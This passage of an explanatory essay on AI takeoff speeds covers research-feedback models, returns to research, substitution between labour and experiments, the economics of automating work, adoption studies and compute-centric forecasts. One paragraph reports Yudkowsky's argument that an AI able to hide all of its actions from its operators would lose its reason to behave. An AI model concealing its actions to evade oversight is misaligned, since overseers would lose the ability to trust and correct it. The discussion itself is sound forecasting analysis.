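The equation so far includes only AI labour as an input to research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and in this scenario the stock of chips is fixed. A million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand people may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a high σ means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A common formula for research done per month, with AI labour L and experiments E weighted equally, is

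research = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Take σ = 0.5, which makes labour and experiments poor substitutes. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

research = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

If L and E both start at 1 and E stays there, ten times as much labour raises research to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Research can never reach 2, however many AI researchers there are.

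Adding this to the feedback loop with r = 2, the most explosive case in the earlier table, turns the explosion into a slowdown even though r stays the same. The first doubling still takes four months, but the next four take about 4.5, 5.5, 7.2 and 9.8 months. Once research per month has nearly stopped growing, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last.

In the intermediate case, σ = 1, research is proportional to the square root of L times the square root of E. Doubling the AI workforce then always raises research by 41%. With r = 2, this exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and every doubling takes four months.

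| With r = 2 | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First five doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI labour matters | 2.8 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| σ = 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| σ = 0.5 | 4.5 months | 9.8 months | 31 months |

Forethought's simulations assume that σ equals 1, which the paper calls an important assumption. There is little evidence on its true value. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Historical data may not settle the question, because AI companies have increased their staff and their chips at fairly similar rates, and as long as the two grow together it hardly matters whether one could replace the other.

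Another option is to ask researchers. Forethought cites interviews done for AI 2027, a scenario of a very fast takeoff. The AI researchers interviewed guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the chips. In the σ = 0.5 example, the same cut in chips would slow research by 82%, so if these researchers are right, the example overstates the effect of having fewer chips.

This doesn't remove the bottleneck, however. We can keep σ at 0.5 and match their answer by giving experiments a weight of about 7% instead of 50%. Unlimited AI labour then raises research at most 13.5-fold. A lab in that position would see a large burst of progress before it hit the limit, and might have no way of knowing beforehand that the limit was coming.

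The best argument against a hard bottleneck is that software progress also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If that computation halves whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and E grows along with L. This helps if small experiments reveal what works in large models, but much less if researchers have to test their ideas at the scale of the newest models and those models always use all the chips available.

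### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research on a fixed stock of chips, so estimates of r come from the years when people did the work. If research input has grown at a steady rate for long enough, cumulative input grows at the same rate, and the model gives

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

The growth rates here are logarithms. If efficiency triples every year and research input also triples, r is 1. If research input only doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

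Eth and Davidson used this method in 2025. They took the pace of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers in the field as a measure of research effort. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1, so AI progress would accelerate once AI did the research. Davidson and Houlden's later paper allows for the limits on experiments and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. It gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

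That range covers almost every possible outcome. If the first doubling takes four months, the third takes nearly three years at r = 0.4, while at r = 3.6 the singularity is ten months away. The range seems to give little indication of which outcome to expect, though it leans slightly towards acceleration.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises November 2026 work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

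The rising research effort needed for each doubling of efficiency is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In the model above, each doubling takes more effort than the one before, whatever r is. It takes 41% more with r = 2, 100% more with r = 1 and 169% more with r = 0.7. The AI workforce doubles each time efficiency does, so AI progress accelerates if the effort needed rises by less than 100% per doubling. Ideas can therefore get harder to find throughout an intelligence explosion. Garicano and Imas need to show something stronger, that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them.

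### The strength of today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask a slightly different question, which is whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips. Their answer multiplies three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency

If the product of the three factors is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The return to research corresponds to r, which is estimated at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The other two factors are needed because AI currently does only part of the research.

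They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if that extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents came into use. This gives a loop strength of about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. They say the 9% figure has been rising.

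The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. This is surprising at first, because Naam credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop.

The gap most likely comes from the middle factor, the response of research effort to AI capability. The 9% comes from reports of how much faster engineers work. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number reflects how much a smarter AI researcher is worth compared with a larger number of them. If the spending share is 10%, research effort rises by only 1.5% to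 3% per index point, and the loop strength is 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range. If the share is 50%, the loop strength is between about 0.5 and just under 1.

There are no public data on the share, and it may be changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could still be small after that growth, but a calculation that assumes 10% could be out of date within months.

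Neither figure deserves much confidence. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also asks for better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

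### Why the estimates disagree

Forethought and Naam disagree partly because they describe different periods. Forethought estimates what would happen after AI takes over all the research, while Naam calculates how strong the loop is now, when people still do much of the research. Both could be right. If r is 1.2 but AI contributes only a small part of research effort, the loop is weak today and becomes self-sustaining when AI can do the rest. A loop strength of 0.2 therefore means that an explosion hasn't started, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one will.

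Researchers disagree even about how fast software has improved in the past. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training on small models, to 10-fold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. That difference alone is enough to change the forecast from progress that fizzles out to a rapid explosion.

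The low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found faster progress on large models, at about 2.5 times a year. If some new algorithms help only at large scale, part of what looks like software progress came from having more chips, and would be harder to repeat with a fixed number of them.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as research input. Eth and Davidson counted only people, while Cunningham and colleagues also count experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers, weighting each input by what companies spend on it. Suppose efficiency triples each year, a third of research spending goes on staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold, and the rest goes on chips, which grow 3.3-fold. Then r is 1.2 if we count only staff and 1.0 if we count both. Even 1.0 is too optimistic for an explosion on a fixed number of chips, because two-thirds of the input would stop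 growing.

Lewis's objection about unequal units also applies to Smith's summary of Garicano and Imas, which concerns the price of a unit of progress. A rising price could mean that ideas are getting harder to find or that the units are getting bigger.

A model by Karthik Tadepalli in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, helps explain why such different answers can all look reasonable. Tadepalli separates two kinds of software progress. Capability improvements let AI do research tasks it couldn't do before, and efficiency improvements let the same chips do more of the tasks it can already do. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If AI does half of a project's work and people do the other half at their usual pace, making the AI a thousand times more efficient can't make the project more than about twice as fast. If AI can do all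 the work but each AI researcher needs many chips, a fixed stock of chips can't support many of them.

Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion and that efficiency is on the borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of many simulations run with different plausible inputs. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, and AI companies could reduce that uncertainty considerably by publishing how much computation they used to train their recent models.

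## The gradual regime and how AI fills economic niches

A gradual takeoff would depend on a feedback loop that runs through the wider economy. AI takes over some paid work, developers use the customers' money and data to build a better system, and that system takes over work that was too hard for the last one. This loop is slower than the one in which AI does AI research, which runs inside a handful of companies.

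A niche is a task or job with its own price, tolerance for mistakes and data. Translating a menu and translating a patent take similar skills, but they are different niches because a mistake in a patent can lose a lawsuit rather than just confuse a diner. AI enters a niche when using it, including checking and correcting its work, becomes cheaper than paying a person.

### When a machine gets the job

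*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a simple version of this rule, in which firms give a task to a machine once the machine does more of it per dollar than a worker does. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in the paper's American data. An economy could therefore hand a lot of work to AI before its productivity statistics showed much gain.

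Having AI attempt a task often costs very little. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that a one-hour task that would cost $30 from a person costs about $0.30 from a coding agent. Firms would already have handed over nearly all such tasks if they didn't also need somebody to check the work, fix it, fit it into the rest of the business and answer for it if it goes wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking as the main limit on how much of what AI can do is worth paying for. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI can do 60% of tasks and that these other costs limit its use to 80% of those, or about 48% of all tasks. Because the 60% and 80% are inputs to a model, they illustrate the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for but don't measure it.

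### A worked example

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 for an hour spent reconciling a client's accounts, and AI will attempt the job for $0.30. Checking the result takes 50 minutes, or $25, because the checker has to go through the same accounts. If the check finds an error, the bookkeeper redoes the job for $30. An error that nobody catches costs the firm $600. To keep things simple, the bookkeeper never makes mistakes and the checks find everything. If e is the AI's error rate, the average cost of a job is

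with checking: 0.30 + 25 + 30e

without checking: 0.30 + 600e

| AI's error rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $31.30 | $120.30 | Bookkeeper, at $30 |
| 15% | $29.80 | $90.30 | AI with checking |
| 5% | $26.80 | $30.30 | AI with checking |
| 4% | $26.50 | $24.30 | AI without checking |
| 1% | $25.60 | $6.30 | AI without checking |

At 80% reliability the firm keeps its bookkeeper, even though the AI costs a hundredth as much. (Todd gives 80% as the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, on one-hour software tasks.) At 85% the niche opens to the AI, although the firm saves only 20 cents a job. The big savings come when the firm can stop checking the AI's work. Going from 80% to 96% reliability cuts the cost of a job by $5.70, and going from 96% to 99% cuts it by another $18.

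Reliability also changes what the AI's supplier can charge. The firm would pay at most $0.50 per attempt at a 15% error rate, and up to $24 at a 1% error rate, before going back to the bookkeeper. Competition between suppliers would probably keep the price well below $24, but revenue from a niche can still grow much faster than the AI's ability.

Other niches have very different thresholds. When mistakes are caught immediately at no cost, as when a program fails an automatic test, AI is worth trying even if it fails 98 times out of 100. If an uncaught mistake costs $60,000, the firm can't stop checking the AI's work until it makes fewer than about one error in 2,400 jobs. So AI first fills the niches where checking costs little and mistakes do little damage, then moves into harder ones as its error rate falls.

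A niche can also supply data. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines keep becoming more productive as data accumulates, and they take on more tasks until they do all of them, at least where tasks depend on one another. This is a long-run result, and it would hold whether the process took ten years or three hundred.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one. This supports a gradual path only if the slightly worse AI is nearly as useful and companies sell it as soon as it is profitable. If all of this holds, earlier systems will already have changed the world by the time each powerful one arrives.

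Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI comes first, but denies that it must be nearly as useful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a chain reaction, it had almost reached one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might do almost nothing. Yudkowsky also doesn't think any firm that almost came up with Jeff Bezos's plan before Bezos did is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today, though one should be if near misses were nearly as useful.

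The bookkeeping example fits this pattern, since an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to the firm and one that is right 85% of the time gets all the work. But an economy contains thousands of niches with different thresholds, so the total amount of work AI does can rise smoothly even if AI takes over each one overnight. Whether it does depends on how many niches require the same improvement. If a hundred separate improvements each open 1% of the economy, the total rises gradually. If most of the remaining work requires AI to get better at noticing its own mistakes, one advance could open most of it at once. Epoch's staff test gives some support to the second possibility, because the models fell short on judgment across quite different jobs.

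Some capability thresholds have nothing to do with customers. Yudkowsky's example is an AI's ability to hide what it does from its operators. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions still has good reason to behave, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything, and there need not be a profitable stage in between.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that AI might start improving itself. Christiano replied that weaker self-improvement would come first, which is reasonable but leaves open how long the weaker stage would last. Christiano, the best-known advocate of the gradual view, didn't hold it with great confidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

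### Many firms and many tools

In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a small AI project could outgrow the rest of the world only by out-innovating everyone else combined. Hanson describes intelligence as an average over many mental tasks, each of which draws on many modules. To become much better at innovation in general, a system would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than one project can produce. A team that does find an improvement usually sells it, so everyone else improves as well. Hanson compares expecting one project to pull ahead in this way to expecting, in the year 1000, that a single blacksmith could create industry.

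AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives an economic argument for gradual takeoff, which is that most of the value of tools comes from specific ones, and AI should be no different. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) adds that technologies rarely leap ahead, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long, so a technology that did all three would be rarer still.

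Later evidence counts against the part about modules. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion, the first being that high-level design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. Since then, a single kind of model, trained mostly on general text, has learned to write code, prove theorems and do office work. Epoch also found that one dimension explains most of the differences between models' scores. The review of Bostrom suggested that software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

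The part about markets has held up better. Several companies have stayed close together at the front, as Google and Anthropic did in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1. This is evidence against one project leaving the others behind, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because five companies could all go from human level to far beyond it in the same eight months. The market argument also assumes that companies sell their improvements. A company whose best model was worth more as a researcher than as a product might keep it for its own use, and then the rest of the world would stop catching up.

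*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, lists both Hanson and Christiano as expecting the world to change a great deal before AI becomes critically powerful. But it lists Christiano's slow takeoff as including an intelligence explosion and Hanson's as probably not including one.

### Work that AI can't do yet

Many economists expect gradual change because of what they call weak links. Producing almost anything requires many tasks, and an abundance of some doesn't make up for a shortage of others. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even if every task but one became free and unlimited, the remaining task would still limit output.

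Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, all tasks matter equally, and the number of people on each task that AI can't do stays the same. If AI makes half of all tasks free and unlimited, output doubles. At 90% of tasks, output is ten times its old level, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Most of the growth comes from automating the last few tasks. Weak links, the tasks AI can't yet do, therefore delay an explosion in growth but don't rule it out. Output grows slowly for a long time and then very quickly.

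Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 87% of American productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the ones they already did. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. They call the paper preliminary and describe their use of ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year as "heroic".

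Economists also disagree widely about the next ten years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to productivity over a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in a reply, questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

Critics of the weak-links view mostly accept its logic but dispute how long the weak links will last. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented in a talk, because automation could come much earlier than that scenario allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.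 *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough.

A more basic difficulty is that weak links in the economy limit AI's effects, while takeoff as defined here concerns its abilities. A shortage of plumbers can hold back house-building without making the next model less capable. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, since breaking one link is enough to damage the chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system years before it made people much richer.

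### If AI research fills early

All three arguments are much weaker if AI research is one of the first niches that AI fills. AI research has most of the features that make a niche easy to enter. Researchers are expensive. Much of their work is code, which can be easy to check, for example by measuring whether a program speeds up training. AI companies already own the data and the chips. They are also their own customers, so they don't have to sell to a cautious buyer.

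Suppose AI would take ten years to spread through the economy if customer revenue set the pace, but it takes over AI research in year two. From then on, better systems don't have to wait for revenue from the harder niches, and the last eight years of gradual spread may never happen. To most people, the economy in year two would look like the early part of a gradual takeoff, with law firms and hospitals still running trials of AI.

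A defender of the gradual view can answer that AI research consists of many niches. Writing code may be easy to hand over to AI, while choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing time may stay hard. In GovAI's model, progress slows again if the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could run short, including good data and training chips.

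These are real obstacles, and estimates of today's feedback loop suggest it is still too weak to sustain itself. But they will keep takeoff gradual only if the remaining parts of AI research stay hard for more than five years. That is a much stronger claim than that the economy as a whole will change slowly, and the usual arguments for gradualism do little to support it.

### Revenue

If AI is filling economic niches, AI companies' revenue should be growing. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total and would occur even if neither company's growth rate increased.

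In a gradual takeoff, growth like this has to slow soon. Revenue of $10 billion a year, growing 4.7-fold annually, would overtake the output of the world economy in six years. A shortage of chips could also slow growth. Todd estimates that all the world's computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people at the level of GPT-5, and reports that the price of computing rose 30% in four months after years of falling. Higher prices would keep AI out of the least valuable niches.

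### Adoption and productivity

Early studies found that AI had small effects on productivity. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, reports a survey in which AI saved workers 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 software developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Yet Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the resulting productivity gain at 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. Widespread use clearly doesn't guarantee much extra output, but these figures mostly reflect tools that are now outdated.

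*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered newer tools. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30%. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases, so it is fairer to compare the 30% with the 140%.

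Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or people are slow to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

This is probably the best evidence that unautomated work holds back the whole process. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so the two are very poor substitutes. The next stage is measured by the number of files that developers change, and with the study's fitted values, an unlimited supply of new code would raise that number by only about 59%. However, agents that work alongside programmers raised it by 187%, so they must be doing some of the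 later work too. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages as AI improves, and they expect that the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review. By April 2026 the monthly number per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for other changes at the company each month, and estimated that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting up their work to hit the target.

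Even there, adoption took time. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. In code from before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. This company paid for AI tools without limits and its boss was pushing for results, so a hospital or a tax office would presumably take much longer. He and colleagues point to earlier research on computers, which raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work. LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity* reports a similar view from MIT researchers, who think companies will automate many tasks but will probably find it too expensive to replace workers on a large scale.

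The company's spending shows why revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI is doing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the amount it paid Anthropic for the coding agent Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 a month for each developer who submitted code. Over the same period, developers' output, measured in pull requests per developer, rose only about 1.7-fold.

Checking became the bottleneck, much as in the bookkeeping example, so the company handed a lot of it to AI. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't increase, although that measure can miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The need for human review is one of the main reasons to expect a gradual path, but within months AI was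 reviewing more of this company's code than people were.

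## The medium-speed regime and what large budgets buy

OpenAI's researchers use more AI in a day than the developers in He and colleagues' study did in a month. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post on how AI is changing the company's work. Budgets like this would determine the pace of a medium-speed takeoff. AI would do much of the research, but progress would still depend on how many chips companies could pay for and factories could make.

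### What the money goes on

The most familiar use of a large budget is a bigger training run, the long computation that produces a model. Analysts measure its size in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch's estimate that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at this rate soon becomes very expensive. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run 100 times as large would take about 800,000 newer chips for months, and that OpenAI had only about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025.

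Money also pays for experiments to test new ideas. These need chips that a company could otherwise use for training runs or for serving paying customers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a single run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". A company with more chips can do a run that large and still test new ideas.

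A company with spare chips can also run more copies of its AI researchers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per human researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A tenth of the human researchers used at least $23,000 worth of agent work a day. Spread over the whole research staff, that tenth's use comes to at least $2,300 a day per person, so the median leaves out much of the spending. The researchers seem to think the spending is worth it. OpenAI reports that, in answer to a hypothetical question, they said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep their agents.

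So far the agents have contributed more labour than ideas. They completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its main ideas. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with the AI. OpenAI's earlier post of the same title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), says that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in usage.

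Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because an agent has to keep a long record of its work in memory, and the newest chips improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the estimate, explains that growth will probably slow because moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied the capacity of each chip by eight, while the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2. These figures are calculated, and in a test with one model the GB300 achieved about half its calculated output.

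New chips and the factories that make them take the longest to buy. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. A rich company can get a bigger share of the world's chips within months, but the total grows only as fast as factories can make more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

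Some companies are growing much faster than that. Another analysis by Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Growth this fast can't last long. If a company had 10% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled its own every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, it would own all of it in five to six years.

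### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model, published with Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate takeoff speed from budgets. Davidson estimated how far AI had to go, then divided that distance by its rate of progress.

The distance is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, but anything from 10 to 100 million seemed plausible. A comparison with chimpanzees suggests a small gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large takes about ten times as much computation to train. The main reason to expect a large gap is that computers have unusual strengths, such as perfect memory and endless patience, which AI might use to do 20% of tasks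 long before it could do the rest.

Three growth rates determine the speed. Because software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending multiply together, their growth rates add up when we measure them in orders of magnitude:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of operations per dollar + growth of spending

Davidson began with a simple model in which AI doesn't help with research. Effective compute for the largest training run first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (fivefold), then slows to about 0.4 (2.5-fold) once companies can't put a larger share of the world's chips into a single run. At these rates, growing by four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. A fuller simulation, which included more of the obstacles that human researchers face, put this at 12 years. Letting AI do part of the research and enlarge the economy shortened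 it to five years. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

So even in a model built around computing power, AI's own help mattered a great deal. Money mattered most in the shortest takeoffs. In most of those under a year, the gap was small and a company could quickly put far more of the world's chips into its largest training run, often when AI was already doing much of the research. Assuming no sudden jumps, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff in under one year at about 15% and in under five years at 60%, which leaves about 45% for a takeoff of one to five years.

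Several of Davidson's assumptions are now out of date. Davidson assumed software efficiency would double about once a year, but later estimates centre on a tripling each year. The world's supply of AI chips alone now grows about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as Davidson expected effective compute to grow from all three factors combined in the slower phase.

Davidson's estimate of the compute needed to train AGI also looks too high. The median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and the model's median date for AGI was 2043. If a 2026 model was trained with 10^26 operations, and software efficiency tripled every year for six years, its training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. Either AGI needs ten million times more effective compute than that, or it needs much less than Davidson thought. Davidson said that lowering the median to 10^31 would raise the probability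 of a takeoff lasting less than a year from about 25% to about 40%.

Another problem is that AI may take over research work well before most other work. Davidson expected AI to be doing perhaps 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of those in the whole economy. By Davidson's conversion, 1% of the world's cognitive work is worth about $500 billion a year. Understanding AI reports that the AI industry's revenue was running at $345 billion a year in October 2026, which would be 0.7% of that work. Revenue understates what AI can do, because a job that AI does for a hundredth of the human price brings in a hundredth of the money. Still, AI has become useful in research while most of the economy has barely changed, so Davidson's measure of takeoff may start rather late.

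### A crossing time when spending stops

To repeat the calculation with newer numbers, suppose training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, as in Heffernan. Spending on the largest run must then grow about 3.4-fold a year. Suppose also that software efficiency triples.

| Factor | Growth in a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
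| Spending | 3.4-fold | 0.53 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 |
| Software efficiency | 3-fold | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15-fold | 1.18 |

Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 4 / 1.18, or about 3.4 years. Now suppose investors lose patience halfway and spending stays flat from then on. The first two orders still take 1.7 years, but the other two have to come from chips and software, at 0.65 orders a year, and take 3.1 years. The total is 4.8 years, so the halt in spending growth adds about 16 months. If the largest run cost $200 million at the start, the largest run at the end costs about $1.6 billion, instead of the $12 billion it would have cost had spending kept growing.

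| Effective-compute gap | Spending keeps growing | Spending stops halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (one order) | 10 months | 14 months |
| 10,000-fold (four orders) | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 100-million-fold (eight orders) | 6.8 years | 9.6 years |

The size of the gap matters far more here than the fate of the budget, and nobody knows the size of the gap.

The example also assumes that software keeps improving at the same rate after spending stops, but progress could be slower or faster. With no growth in chips for experiments, software efficiency might only double each year, and the four-order crossing would then take nearly six years. If AI researchers became good enough to double the pace of software progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the crossing would take 3.5 years, only slightly longer than if spending had continued.

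### Loops that run through chips

AI could also improve chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two hardware feedback loops in addition to the one in software.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the intellectual work at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines TSMC uses). Better chips run more and better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work of mining materials and building and running factories. The extra chips are used to design better robots.

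| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Months to fit out factories, then many months to make enough chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops have higher estimated chances of accelerating, though Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Historically, doubling total research effort in hardware has produced about five doublings in operations per dollar, far more than the one doubling needed for acceleration, though the figure would be lower if it counted only intellectual work. The production loop could accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as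 many robots, and more than that if they also improve the design.

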